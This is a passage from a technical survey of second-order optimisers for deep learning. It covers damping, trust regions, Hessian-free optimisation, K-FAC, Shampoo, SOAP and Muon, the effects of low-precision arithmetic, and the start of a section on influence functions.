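A negative eigenvalue λ stays negative after damping if γ is smaller than |λ|. The step still goes the wrong way, and it can be longer than the undamped step because λ + γ is closer to zero. For the loss (ab − 1)²/2 at a = b = 0.1, the eigenvalue along the gradient is −0.97, and the undamped step changes both parameters by −0.10, towards the saddle. With γ = 0.9 the change is −1.4, which is 14 times as large. With γ = 1 the direction is right, but the step of 3.3 goes far past the minimum at a = b = 1. With γ = 2 the step is a moderate 0.10, about the same as the saddle-free step.

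The damping γ must be clearly larger than the magnitude of the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue, which can change very quickly. When O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, the magnitude of this eigenvalue was about 10,000 at iteration 20 and about 0.01 at iteration 30. They used γ = 0.1 throughout, which is far too small at iteration 20 but ample at iteration 30. If the Gauss-Newton matrix G replaces the Hessian H, any positive γ makes the system positive definite.

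### Damping and trust regions

A trust region limits the step directly. It minimises the quadratic model gᵀd + ½dᵀHd over all steps no longer than some radius τ. If the limit matters, the method of Lagrange multipliers gives

g + Hd + γd = 0

for some γ ≥ 0, which is the damped system again. The squared length of the damped step is the sum of (vᵢᵀg)²/(λᵢ + γ)² over all eigenvectors. Once γ is large enough to make every λᵢ + γ positive, this length falls steadily as γ rises, so each radius corresponds to one value of γ. (The exception is a gradient with no component along the most negative eigenvector, which can require an extra term in the step.)

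For the loss (100x² + y²)/2 at x = y = 1, the Newton step is (−1, −1), with length 1.41. Limiting the step length to 1.11 corresponds to damping of γ = 1 and gives the step (−0.99, −0.50). Limiting it to 0.5 corresponds to γ of about 100 and gives (−0.50, −0.01). Damping reduces movement in the flat direction first, because moving a given distance in that direction lowers the loss least. The step of length 0.5 lowers the loss from 50.5 to 13.0, while shrinking the whole Newton step to the same length would lower it only to 21.1.

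### Adjusting the damping during training

Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, found that computing γ for a chosen radius was too expensive. He adjusted γ directly instead, with a heuristic in the style of the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, a standard method for least-squares problems. After each step, it computes the ratio

ρ = (actual change in the loss) / (change predicted by the quadratic model).

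If ρ is below 1/4, the model overestimated the improvement, and γ is multiplied by 3/2. If ρ is above 3/4, γ is multiplied by 2/3. Otherwise γ stays the same.

*Application of second-order optimisation for large-scale deep learning* (Suk, 2020) gives a loss on which Newton's method needs damping even though the curvature is positive everywhere. For √(w² + 1), each Newton step replaces w with −w³, so the method diverges from any start with |w| > 1. From w = 2, the step lands at −8. The quadratic model predicts that the loss will fall by 4.5, but it rises by 5.8, so ρ, the ratio of actual to predicted reduction, is −1.3 and the damping increases. With damping γ = 0.5, the step from 2 lands at 0.48. The loss falls by 1.13, while the undamped model predicts a fall of 1.25, so ρ is 0.90 and the damping can decrease.

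Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule. If a step lowers the loss, they accept it and reduce the damping. Otherwise they increase the damping and solve again from the same point. They also point out that many papers confuse two algorithms. Levenberg's original method adds a multiple of the identity, while Marquardt's version adds a multiple of the diagonal of JᵀJ, so that each parameter's damping is proportional to its curvature. Marquardt's version makes the step independent of the units of individual parameters, but a parameter with no curvature, such as a weight of an inactive ReLU neuron, gets no damping. Wang and colleagues therefore raise every diagonal entry to at least 1 per cent of the average.

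### Stopping conjugate gradient early

Even without damping, stopping conjugate gradient (CG) early limits movement in the flattest directions. After k steps, CG has covered a fraction 1 − q(λ) of the Newton step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, where q is a polynomial of degree k with q(0) = 1. When k is small, a polynomial that stays small over the large eigenvalues must remain close to 1 at the very small ones, so CG covers little of the Newton step along their eigenvectors.

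For the loss (100x² + y² + 0.01z²)/2 at x = y = z = 1, CG covers these fractions of the Newton step:

| CG steps | Eigenvalue 100 | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As a rule of thumb, k steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λmax/k², so stopping after k steps resembles damping with γ near λmax/k². Five steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λmax/25, and 100 steps resolve them down to about λmax/10,000.

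Stopping CG early only loosely resembles damping, because CG's filter also depends on the gradient. If the gradient in this example had equal components in all three directions, two CG steps would move 0.99, 1.99 and 0.02 times as far as the Newton step in those directions. CG would then overshoot in the middle direction, which damping never does when the eigenvalues are positive.

O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues write that CG removes errors along large eigenvalues more aggressively than along small ones, and that MINRES and GMRES do not. The contrast arises because they measure the errors differently. Their formula for CG weights the squared distance from the solution by the eigenvalue λ, while their formula for MINRES and GMRES uses the residual, which already contains a factor of λ. In terms of squared distance, MINRES weights by λ² and so favours large eigenvalues even more than CG does.

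### The Hessian-free method

Martens combined damping and truncated CG in an algorithm for deep networks. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that such methods are called "Hessian-free" because they use second derivatives only through matrix-vector products.

1. Compute the gradient on the whole training set, and choose a large mini-batch for the curvature products.
2. Run CG on (G + γI)d = −g, starting from the solution that CG found in the previous iteration.
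3. Precondition CG with a diagonal matrix. Each entry is the sum of that parameter's squared per-example gradients plus γ, raised to the power 0.75.
4. Stop when the quadratic model improves by less than 0.05 per cent per CG step, averaged over at least the last ten steps.
5. Work back through saved points of the CG run for as long as the true loss keeps falling, and take the step where that search ends.
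6. Update the parameters and adjust γ using ρ.

The Gauss-Newton matrix G consistently gave much better steps than the Hessian H, even where H had no negative curvature, and products with G took about half the memory and nearly half the time. The mini-batch used for these products stays the same throughout a conjugate gradient (CG) run because CG relies on relations between its search directions, which a changing matrix would destroy. Computing the full gradient is practical because each iteration needs only one, compared with up to hundreds of curvature products.

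The stopping rule uses the value of the quadratic model instead of the residual. In a typical run, Martens saw this value fall steadily while the residual fluctuated wildly and started to shrink only near the end.

Starting CG from the previous solution, called a warm start, improved performance by an order of magnitude. His likely explanation is that the old solution is wrong mainly in steep directions, which CG corrects within a few steps. The flat directions change less between iterations, so progress along them carries over. Warm starts partly undo the filtering from early stopping because several CG runs can resolve a direction that is too flat for one.

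Martens tested Hessian-free optimisation on three deep autoencoders that gradient descent had failed to train well. The best existing approach first trained the layers one at a time (pre-training), then tuned the whole network with a non-linear form of CG. Hessian-free optimisation started from random weights. Compared with the existing approach, it reduced the training error on images of synthetic curves from 0.74 to 0.11 and the test error from 0.82 to 0.20. On MNIST, the training error fell from 2.31 to 1.64, but the test error rose from 2.72 to 2.78. With a penalty on the weights, the test error fell from 2.61 to 2.55. The method was clearly better at optimisation, but it substantially improved test error only on the curves.

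Martens (2010) concluded that deep networks had been difficult to train because of ill-conditioning, not poor local minima. In *Learning Recurrent Neural Networks with Hessian-Free Optimization*, Martens and Sutskever (2011) added a new damping scheme and trained recurrent networks that outperformed the LSTM, the leading sequence model of the time.

### Why it fell out of use

Hessian-free optimisation did not keep its advantage over simpler methods. *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013) showed that stochastic gradient descent with momentum could train deep and recurrent networks to levels that only Hessian-free optimisation had reached before. A well-designed random initialisation and a schedule that slowly increased the momentum were both crucial. Part of the earlier difficulty had therefore come from poor initialisation. Hessian-free optimisation needs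 hundreds of matrix-vector products per update, which was hard to justify once momentum gave similar results with a few lines of code.

Several papers tried to improve Hessian-free optimization. *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning* (Vinyals and Povey, 2011) built the subspace that CG would search, then minimised the loss itself over that subspace on a subset of the data, instead of relying on the quadratic model. In *Saddle-free Hessian-free Optimization*, Arjovsky (2015) argued that second-order methods saw limited use because of their computing requirements and because they are attracted to saddle points, and proposed an algorithm to address both problems. *Block-Diagonal Hessian-Free Optimization* (2017) returned to the method because second-order steps scale better to large mini-batches than gradient steps do.

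### Krylov solvers and low-rank steps compared

O'Leary-Roseberry and colleagues compared four ways of approximating a damped Newton step. Three use the Krylov solvers CG, MINRES and GMRES. The fourth is their low-rank version of the saddle-free step, which divides the gradient by |λ| + γ along the r eigenvectors it computes and by γ in all other directions.

This low-rank filter changes abruptly at the cutoff between kept and discarded eigenvalues. If the first discarded eigenvalue is 1 and γ is 0.1, a full step in that direction is ten times the Newton step and ends nine times as far from the minimum as it started. A low-rank method therefore needs either a small step size or enough eigenvectors to cover the eigenvalues down to about γ.

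Each method had the same number of passes through the network, and the results are averages over 50 starting points. For CIFAR-10, the table shows each method at the setting that gave it the lowest test error.

| Method | MNIST test error | CIFAR-10 training error | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton-CG | 0.059 | 3,872 | 4,144 |
| Newton-GMRES | 0.052 | 4,305 | 4,338 |
| Newton-MINRES | 0.064 | 4,272 | 4,350 |
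| Low-rank saddle-free Newton | 0.062 | 4,126 | 4,264 |
| Gradient descent | 0.061 | 4,345 | 4,397 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.071 | 814 | 4,333 |
| Adam | 0.061 | 959 | 4,804 |

On both datasets, a Newton method had the lowest test error. But on CIFAR-10, stochastic gradient descent and Adam had training errors at least four times lower than any Newton method in the table, so the test result is not evidence that the Newton methods optimise better.

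The gap between GMRES and MINRES on MNIST is odd, because the two produce identical steps for a symmetric matrix in exact arithmetic. With 50 runs each, a difference of 0.012 is probably too large to be chance. GMRES keeps all its earlier vectors and MINRES does not, so rounding error may explain the difference, or the two implementations may have stopped at different points. Both methods also did poorly on CIFAR-10 when started from random weights, so those runs had to begin with two steps of gradient descent.

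For the low-rank method on MNIST, raising r from 20 to 60 lowered the test error from 0.070 to 0.062. The group estimated the Hessian's effective rank at 60 or 70, so this result fits the argument about the filter's edge.

### Matrix-free optimisers since 2025

Recent Gauss-Newton optimisers often keep the damping fixed, although Martens had ruled this out because the scale of the curvature keeps changing. With a Krylov solver, fixed damping takes almost no extra work. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* (2026), for instance, applies it inside the matrix-vector product.

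*Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026) uses a damping of 0.001, at most 20 CG steps and a line search to set the step length. On its test problems, which include regression tasks, this method generally matched or outperformed Adam and several newer optimisers, often in comparable or less computing time. The line search probably makes up for some of the lost flexibility, although it shortens the step equally in all directions.

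Korbit and Zanon (2026), in *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy*, filter much more strongly, with γ = 1 and at most five CG steps. Their method keeps the part of G that separates the correct class from all the others together, and drops the part that distinguishes the wrong classes from one another. When they trained a classifier on fixed image features, the dropped part made up 41 per cent of the sum of G's eigenvalues by the end of training. Test accuracy was still 44.4 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent with the full G. In a separate two-dimensional example, they showed that stronger damping makes the dropped part matter less, so the similar accuracies may be due as much to the damping as to the quality of the approximation.

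They also trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100. Their method reached 67.1 per cent test accuracy, and the full G 66.8. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum reached 68.2 and was faster, although the Gauss-Newton methods had received only limited tuning.

Wang and colleagues avoid the conjugate gradient method because an accurate solution takes many passes through the network and needs a preconditioner suited to the task. They rewrite the damped system with one equation per training example instead of one per parameter. Eight GPUs can then compute an exact step for a network with a billion parameters. In single precision, the rewritten system had an error of at most 1.3 per cent in cases where the standard form had an error of 21 to 280 per cent. Wang and colleagues tested speed and correctness but not whether the steps train large networks well. With one residual per example, a batch of 256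 gives curvature in at most 256 of the billion directions.

### Does damping remove the information that matters?

The argument for Newton's method depends largely on its progress in flat directions, which damping slows. Martens gives the example of two neurons with almost identical weights. The direction that makes them differ has both a tiny gradient and a tiny curvature. If both are 10⁻⁴, Newton's method moves by 1, but adding a damping term γ = 0.01 to the curvature reduces the step to about 0.01.

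Meterez and colleagues found that most of the removable loss in the language model they measured lay in low-curvature directions. If γ equals the 100,000th eigenvalue of G, a damped step covers half the Newton distance along that eigenvalue's direction. Along the direction of the 10-millionth eigenvalue, which is about 80 times smaller, it covers only about 1 per cent. Stopping CG early has a similar effect. Martens tried several rules that ended CG sooner. They sped up the start of training, but in the long run the loss consistently fell more slowly and results on new data were worse.

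The reply is that these directions are often too noisy to use. Suppose the parameters are a distance c from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and the measured gradient component is λc plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The damping that minimises the expected squared distance after one step is

γ = σ²/(λc²),

and the fraction of the Newton step it keeps is

(λc)²/[(λc)² + σ²].

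The best fraction of the Newton step to take along a Hessian eigenvector is λ²c²/(λ²c² + σ²), the share of the expected squared gradient component that is signal. Here λ is the eigenvalue, c is the distance to the minimum along that eigenvector, and σ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise. With λ = 10⁻⁵, c = 1 and σ = 10⁻⁴, the best fraction is about 1 per cent, so heavy damping loses almost no useful progress. If σ is 10⁻⁶, the best fraction is about 99 per cent, and the same damping loses nearly all of the available progress. Reducing σ that much takes a batch 10,000 times as large.

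For cross-entropy, if the labels are about as random as the model predicts, the variance of the gradient noise along an eigenvector of G is roughly λ/N for a batch of N examples. The formula then gives a best damping of about 1/(Nc²), which does not depend on the eigenvalue, so a single γ may suit all directions. This γ should fall as batches grow and rise as the parameters approach the minimum. The Levenberg-Marquardt rule does not adjust γ for this noise if it computes ρ on the batch that produced the step, because a step that fits noise in the batch still lowers the loss on that batch as predicted.

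The experiments are broadly consistent with this calculation. Martens computed gradients on the full training set, so they had no sampling noise for the training loss, and long CG runs helped. But he computed the curvature products on mini-batches, and found that extra CG steps could do harm if the batch was too small or unrepresentative, or if γ was too low.

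## Do Kronecker-factored and matrix-root optimisers escape the problem?

Hessian-free optimisation needs many curvature products for every training step. K-FAC, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon avoid this by treating each weight matrix separately and working with matrices no larger than the layer is wide. Small matrices are much easier to invert accurately than a whole Hessian, so these methods escape part of the problem. But the small matrices can have condition numbers in the millions, which is too high for 16-bit arithmetic, and all four methods ignore curvature between layers.

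### K-FAC replaces each layer's curvature with two small matrices

*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, which approximates the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the gradients, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions instead of the training set. For squared error and cross-entropy, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix G up to a constant factor.

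Take a layer that multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, and let s be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One example's gradient for W is the matrix saᵀ, and the layer's block of G is the average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ssᵀ). The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the first matrix with that entry times the whole second matrix. K-FAC swaps the average of the products for the product of the averages:

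average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ssᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S,

where A is the average of aaᵀ and S the average of ssᵀ. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the product of the inverses, as *Efficient Approximations of the Fisher Matrix in Neural Networks* (2022) explains, so the step for the layer is

−S⁻¹ ∇W A⁻¹,

with ∇W the gradient arranged in the shape of W. For a layer from 1,000 neurons to 1,000, inverting these two small matrices takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations, compared with about 10¹⁸ for the full curvature block.

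The swap is exact if a and s are statistically independent, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a and s are single numbers, with a = 10 and s = 0.1 for half the examples, and a = 0.1 and s = 10 for the other half. The curvature a²s² is 1 for every example, but K-FAC's estimate is about 2,500.

### The condition numbers multiply

The eigenvalues of A ⊗ S are all the products of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S, so its condition number is κ(A) times κ(S). If both factors have a condition number of 10⁴, their Kronecker product has a condition number of 10⁸.

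Rounding does less damage than this number suggests, because K-FAC solves with A and S separately and never forms their product. The rounding errors from the two solves add instead of multiplying, so the error bound is about (κ(A) + κ(S))u. In single precision this is 0.0012, compared with 6 for the full product. In bfloat16, however, the bound is 80 even for the separate factors.

A relative error in the gradient caused by noise can still grow by a factor of up to 10⁸, however accurately K-FAC inverts the factors.

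K-FAC's averaging can also worsen the conditioning of its factors, A and S. It keeps each as an exponential average, shrinking the old average by a fixed percentage before adding each new batch. *Randomized K-FACs* (2022) points out that the factors' eigenvalues must therefore fall off rapidly, and uses this to reduce the computation from cubic to quadratic in the layer's width. For example, if the old average is multiplied by 0.95 at each update and each batch has ten examples, the last 90 batches span at most 900 directions, and all older batches together have a weight of 1 per cent. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and its input vectors have similar lengths, the 100 smallest eigenvalues of A then share at most 1 per cent of the total. This argument is weak for language models, because one batch can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

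Damping runs into a difficulty of its own here, because the inverse of A ⊗ S + γI does not split into two small inverses. K-FAC instead damps each factor:

(A + π√γ I) ⊗ (S + (√γ/π) I),

where π is a positive number that balances the scales of the two factors. Multiplying this out gives the intended A ⊗ S + γI plus two unwanted terms, π√γ I ⊗ S and (√γ/π) A ⊗ I. The table shows their effect when both factors have eigenvalues 1 and 10⁻⁴, with γ = 10⁻⁴ and π = 1.

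| Eigenvalues of A and S | Undamped product | Exact damping | Factored damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.0001 | 1.02 |
| 1 and 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |
| 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Exact and factored damping both reduce the condition number from 10⁸ to 10⁴. But in a direction that is steep for one factor and flat for the other, exact damping keeps half of the Newton step, while factored damping keeps only 1 per cent.

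### Every layer corrects the whole error

K-FAC sets the curvature between layers to zero, which *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) describes as assuming that layers are independent. In the loss (ab − 1)²/2, for example, a and b are two layers with one weight each. K-FAC keeps their curvatures, b² and a², which form the diagonal of G, and drops the off-diagonal entries.

From a = b = 1.1, each layer takes a step that would remove the whole error if the other layer stayed fixed. Together, the two steps correct for nearly twice the error, taking the product ab from 1.21 to 0.83. The next step takes it back to 1.21. When a = b, every step replaces a with 1/a, so the method oscillates forever. Steps with the full G converge quickly from the same point.

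Here, halving K-FAC's step gives exactly the same result as using the full G. In a deep network, no single scaling factor does this, because some changes to the output involve many layers and others only one.

### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo, which Gupta, Koren and Singer introduced in 2018, works with the gradients alone. For each weight matrix it accumulates

R = sum of ∇W∇Wᵀ and C = sum of ∇Wᵀ∇W

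over the training steps, and moves along −R^(−1/4) ∇W C^(−1/4). The inverse fourth root of a matrix has the same eigenvectors, with each eigenvalue λ replaced by λ^(−1/4).

The fourth roots undo the squaring in R and C. If the gradient is the same at every step, a singular value σ of ∇W appears as σ² in both matrices, apart from a common factor, and each inverse fourth root turns this into σ^(−1/2). The product σ · σ^(−1/2) · σ^(−1/2) is 1, so all non-zero singular values of the step are equal.

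Taking a root also compresses the spectrum. The inverse of a matrix with condition number 10⁸ has the same condition number, but the inverse fourth root has a condition number of only 100. Errors in small eigenvalues also matter less. If rounding makes one of them seven times too large, the inverse is wrong by a factor of 7 and the inverse fourth root by a factor of 1.6. But small eigenvalues are still hard to compute accurately. In single precision, an eigenvalue 10⁸ times smaller than the largest is below the rounding error and may be computed as negative, in which case it has no real fourth root. A small amount of damping usually prevents this.

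Taking roots is a drawback if the aim is to correct for curvature, because it leaves some of the ill-conditioning in place. Suppose a layer's curvature is C ⊗ R, with a condition number of 10⁸. Inverting it fully would reduce the condition number to 1, while inverse square roots of R and C would leave 10⁴, and Shampoo's inverse fourth roots would leave 10⁶. Parshakova, Gower and Orenstein (2026), in *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening*, give a different reason for preferring square roots. If the gradient noise has a Kronecker-factored covariance, inverse square roots of its factors rescale the noise to the same size in every direction.

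*Towards Guided Descent* describes SOAP as Adam in Shampoo's rotated space. SOAP uses only the eigenvectors of R and C. It rotates the gradient into the coordinates given by those eigenvectors, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. For example, a layer with two inputs and one output might have the curvature matrix [50.5, 49.5; 49.5, 50.5]. Its eigenvalues are 100 and 1, but its diagonal entries are equal, so scaling each weight separately leaves the condition number at 100. In SOAP's coordinates, the diagonal entries are 100 and 1. If the average squared gradients are proportional to these, dividing by their square roots reduces the condition number to 10.

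A rotation has a condition number of 1, so SOAP never inverts a small eigenvalue of R or C. It also estimates a separate scale for each rotated coordinate, which avoids errors like the factor of 2,500 above. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues are still sensitive to rounding, and Adam's estimates become outdated when the rotation changes.

### Inverses and roots in low precision

Anil and colleagues, who scaled up Shampoo in 2020, found condition numbers so large on real workloads that they had to compute the inverse roots in double precision. Distributed Shampoo, a later implementation for many GPUs, has an option called grafting, which gives each layer's step the length another optimiser would have used. This prevents a badly computed root from making the step too long, but the step can still point in the wrong direction. Parshakova and colleagues ran Distributed Shampoo with Adam's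 step lengths and recomputed the preconditioner only every 100 steps. This saves time, but Lin, Dangel and colleagues (2023) warn in *Structured Inverse-Free Natural Gradient* that infrequent updates can cause instability, especially in low precision.

The clearest measurements concern Newton-Schulz iteration, which inverts a matrix using only multiplications and so suits GPUs. To invert Z, it repeats

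X ← X(2I − ZX).

Each step squares the error 1 − λx, where x is the current estimate of 1/λ for an eigenvalue λ of Z. Parshakova and colleagues start from Z divided by the sum of its squared entries, so for the smallest eigenvalue, λx starts at 1/κ² or less and roughly doubles at each step until it nears 1. The iteration therefore needs at least about 2 log₂ κ steps, or 38 for κ = 4.7 × 10⁵.

They ran it on a 768 × 768 average of ∇Wᵀ∇W, taken from one feed-forward layer of a 124-million-parameter language model after 400 training steps. This matrix had a condition number of about 2 × 10⁶, which damping of 10⁻⁸ reduced to 4.7 × 10⁵. A second, artificial matrix had a condition number of about 10⁸ after the same damping. The residual in the table is the size of I − ZX, which is about 28 when X is zero.

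| Precision | Language-model matrix | Artificial matrix |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | breaks down at step 37 | breaks down at step 35 |
| Single | residual 0.079 at step 42 | breaks down at step 60 |
| Double | residual 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | residual 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ at step 65 |

"Breaks down" means that the computation returned infinite or undefined values. This happened in exactly the three cases where κu exceeded 1. Rounding errors in ZX can reach about κu, and squaring an error greater than 1 makes it grow.

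In some of their training runs, adding inversion steps caused divergence. The group's optimiser also ended with a higher loss when it used full row and column matrices than when it used diagonal ones, which need no matrix inversion. Numerical error may explain part of that gap, but the experiment does not separate it from the other effects of a simpler preconditioner.

### K-FAC without inverses

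K-FAC has the same weakness. Lin and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-100 and found K-FAC unstable in bfloat16. PyTorch and JAX have no 16-bit matrix inverse, so an implementation has to convert the factors to single precision first, which can't restore digits they have already lost. The derivatives in S can also be so small or large that their squares fall outside the number format's range.

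Their alternative, IKFAC, never inverts anything. It stores a matrix K such that KKᵀ approximates (A + λI)⁻¹, where λ is the damping, and corrects K a little at each update:

K ← K[I − (β/2)(KᵀUK + λKᵀK − I)].

U is the new batch's value of aaᵀ, and β is the weight that K-FAC's average would give to that batch. The correction is zero when KKᵀ is the inverse of U + λI. A second matrix does the same for S. For small β, the result closely matches K-FAC. On VGG, the method performed about as well as K-FAC in single precision and remained stable in bfloat16.

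Storing K instead of the inverse probably also helps, because K has only the square root of the condition number. If A + λI has a condition number of 10⁴, K has one of 100, which is within the limit of about 250 for bfloat16. However, the update can still overshoot when the curvature changes suddenly. With β = 0.1 and K = 1, a jump in the damped curvature from 1 to 101 multiplies K by −4, and the next correction is even larger.

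SINGD, a more general version, restricts K to simple forms such as diagonal or block-diagonal matrices. With diagonal factors, it used no more memory than AdamW and did no worse on VGG than with full factors. Neither IKFAC nor SINGD reduces the amplification of gradient noise, since both approximate the inverse that K-FAC uses.

### Muon's fixed polynomial

Muon, introduced in 2024, keeps a running average of a layer's recent gradients, the momentum matrix M, but no second-moment matrices. It moves along the nearest matrix whose singular values all equal 1. If the singular value decomposition of M is UΣVᵀ, that matrix is UVᵀ. Shampoo would take the same step if it used only the current M in R and C, so Optax, an optimiser library for JAX, documents Muon as a variant of Shampoo.

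To avoid the slow decomposition, Muon divides M by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and applies the same polynomial five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.

Each application of the polynomial turns a singular value x into ax + bx³ + cx⁵ and leaves the singular vectors unchanged. PyTorch's *Muon* defaults to a = 3.4445, b = −4.775 and c = 2.0315. *The Polar Express* (Amsel, Persson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same values to a numerical search by Keller Jordan. The classical Newton-Schulz polynomial of the same degree has a = 1.875, b = −1.25 and c = 0.375.

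| Singular value at the start | After five classical steps | After five Muon steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Each step multiplies very small singular values by a = 3.4445, so five steps multiply them by about 485. Singular values below about 0.0015 of the norm end below 0.7, and those below 0.0001 remain close to zero. The language-model matrix that Parshakova and colleagues inverted had a condition number of 2 × 10⁶, which corresponds to singular values that differ by a factor of about 1,400. If a momentum matrix had the same spread, its smallest singular value would end at about a third or less.

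More steps would raise these small values, but Muon's polynomial does not converge to 1. Successive steps take a singular value of 1 to 0.70, 1.11, 0.72, 1.09 and back to 0.70. Jordan gave up exact convergence for a steep slope near zero, which makes small singular values grow quickly.

The polynomial works in bfloat16 because its output is bounded. Any singular value between 0 and 1.2 stays in that range at every iteration, whereas an inverse turns the smallest eigenvalues into the largest. Rounding can still make the result wrong in the directions with the smallest singular values, but it can't make the update arbitrarily large.

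### Better polynomials since 2025

*What's Muon?* criticises the original coefficients for scattering the singular values, and proposes different coefficients for each step. Polar Express, the method of Amsel and colleagues, chooses each step's polynomial to minimise its largest deviation from 1 on an interval. The first interval is assumed to contain all the singular values, and each polynomial maps its interval to a narrower one around 1, which is used for the next step. Amsel and colleagues prove that this greedy choice also gives the best possible result for the whole sequence.

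On a test matrix with singular values between 10⁻⁶ and 1, classical Newton-Schulz made almost no progress for 17 steps. This is consistent with its slope of 1.875 at zero, since 17 steps enlarge the smallest singular value only about 44,000-fold and it must grow a million-fold to reach 1. Muon's polynomial reached an error of about 0.3 after 11 steps and stopped improving. Polar Express was very accurate after 11 steps when given the smallest singular value, but a guess that was wrong by a factor of 100 delayed it by a few steps.

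For training, "The Polar Express" assumes a smallest singular value of 10⁻³, because bfloat16 has a precision of about 0.004 and rounding usually lifts singular values that are much smaller than this. To protect against rounding errors, it also divides the input of each polynomial by 1.01, in case a singular value has drifted above the interval, and uses slightly suboptimal polynomials in the early steps because these oscillate less.

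More accurate orthogonalisation helps Muon only up to a point. On a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, five or six steps of Polar Express gave a lower final loss than two or three. More steps brought no further improvement, and neither did an exact singular value decomposition, which doubled the time per training step. The weakest directions of M may contain mostly gradient noise and rounding error, in which case stopping after five or six steps has much the same effect as damping.

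Other refinements restore some of the statistics that Muon dropped. NorMuon rescales the rows of the orthogonalised matrix by a running average of their size. MND-Muon, from Parshakova and colleagues, rescales the rows and columns of the gradient before orthogonalising it. Both need far less memory than Shampoo, which stores 5.25 times as many numbers as Muon for a layer four times as wide as it is tall.

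### Estimating curvature or normalising the update

Of the four methods, only K-FAC is designed to approximate G, and even K-FAC often uses the training labels instead of labels drawn from the network's predictions. Lin and colleagues do this and acknowledge that it has no clear theoretical justification as an approximation to the Hessian.

Shampoo and SOAP measure the size of gradients, which may or may not resemble curvature. At a = b = 1 in the two-parameter example, G has an eigenvalue of 2 but the gradient is zero, so gradient statistics collected there would be zero however steep the valley is. *Matrix Optimizers* treats a preconditioner more generally as a measure of distance between parameter settings. On that view, the preconditioner only has to even out how sensitive the parameters are and doesn't need to estimate the Hessian.

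Muon only normalises the update. In a layer with a single weight, it keeps just the sign of the gradient. If x and y in the loss (100x² + y²)/2 belong to separate layers, Muon moves both by the same distance, although their curvatures differ by a factor of 100. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no momentum, it moves x from 0.001 past the minimum to −0.009, so it needs a declining learning rate to settle there.

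| Method | Statistics for each layer | Relation to curvature | What it leaves uncorrected within a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | inputs and output derivatives | approximates G | dependence between inputs and derivatives |
| Shampoo | products of gradient matrices | indirect | part of the spread, because of the roots |
| SOAP | the same, plus Adam's averages in rotated coordinates | indirect | part of the spread, because of Adam's square root |
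| Muon | momentum only | none | any curvature that the gradient's size does not reveal |

Researchers also tend not to use Muon on some of the most unevenly curved parts of a language model. Amsel and colleagues, following common practice, trained the embeddings and the final layer with AdamW, and Meterez and colleagues found most of the Hessian's largest eigenvalues in the final layer.

None of the four methods corrects for curvature between layers or follows negative curvature, because each uses a separate positive definite preconditioner for every layer. It is also unclear how much they even out the long tail of small eigenvalues. Meterez and colleagues showed that Adam's diagonal preconditioner barely changes the tail's shape, but the results described here for K-FAC, Shampoo and Muon are losses and numerical errors, not the spectrum of the preconditioned Hessian.

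## What happens to influence functions, which need the inverse Hessian itself?

An influence function estimates how a trained model's prediction would change if one training example had been left out, without retraining the model. The estimate is the product of a gradient, the inverse Hessian and a second gradient. The method comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Researchers use it to find mislabelled examples and to trace a language model's output to its training text, a task called training data attribution.

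### The formula and its assumptions

Write ℓ(z) for the loss on one example z, and suppose that the parameters θ minimise the average loss L over N examples. Removing z amounts to minimising L − εℓ(z) with ε = 1/N, apart from a constant factor. At the new minimum, ∇L − ε∇ℓ(z) = 0. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε shows that removal moves the parameters by about H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/N. The loss on a query example q then changes by about

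(1/N) ∇ℓ(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

A positive value means that the loss on q would rise without z, so z helped the model with q. Ranking every training example for one query requires solving a single linear system for H⁻¹∇ℓ(q), then taking the dot product of the solution with each training gradient. This works very well in simple models. For example, if the model is the average of 100 measurements, H is 1 and the formula predicts the effect of removing a measurement to within 1 per cent.

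Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, state that influence functions rely on the loss being strictly convex and the Hessian H being positive definite at its minimum. Deep networks violate both assumptions. Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, so the change measured by retraining without z also includes the effect of training for longer. The minima form valleys, so there is no single new minimum, and two runs on the same data can end with different parameters.

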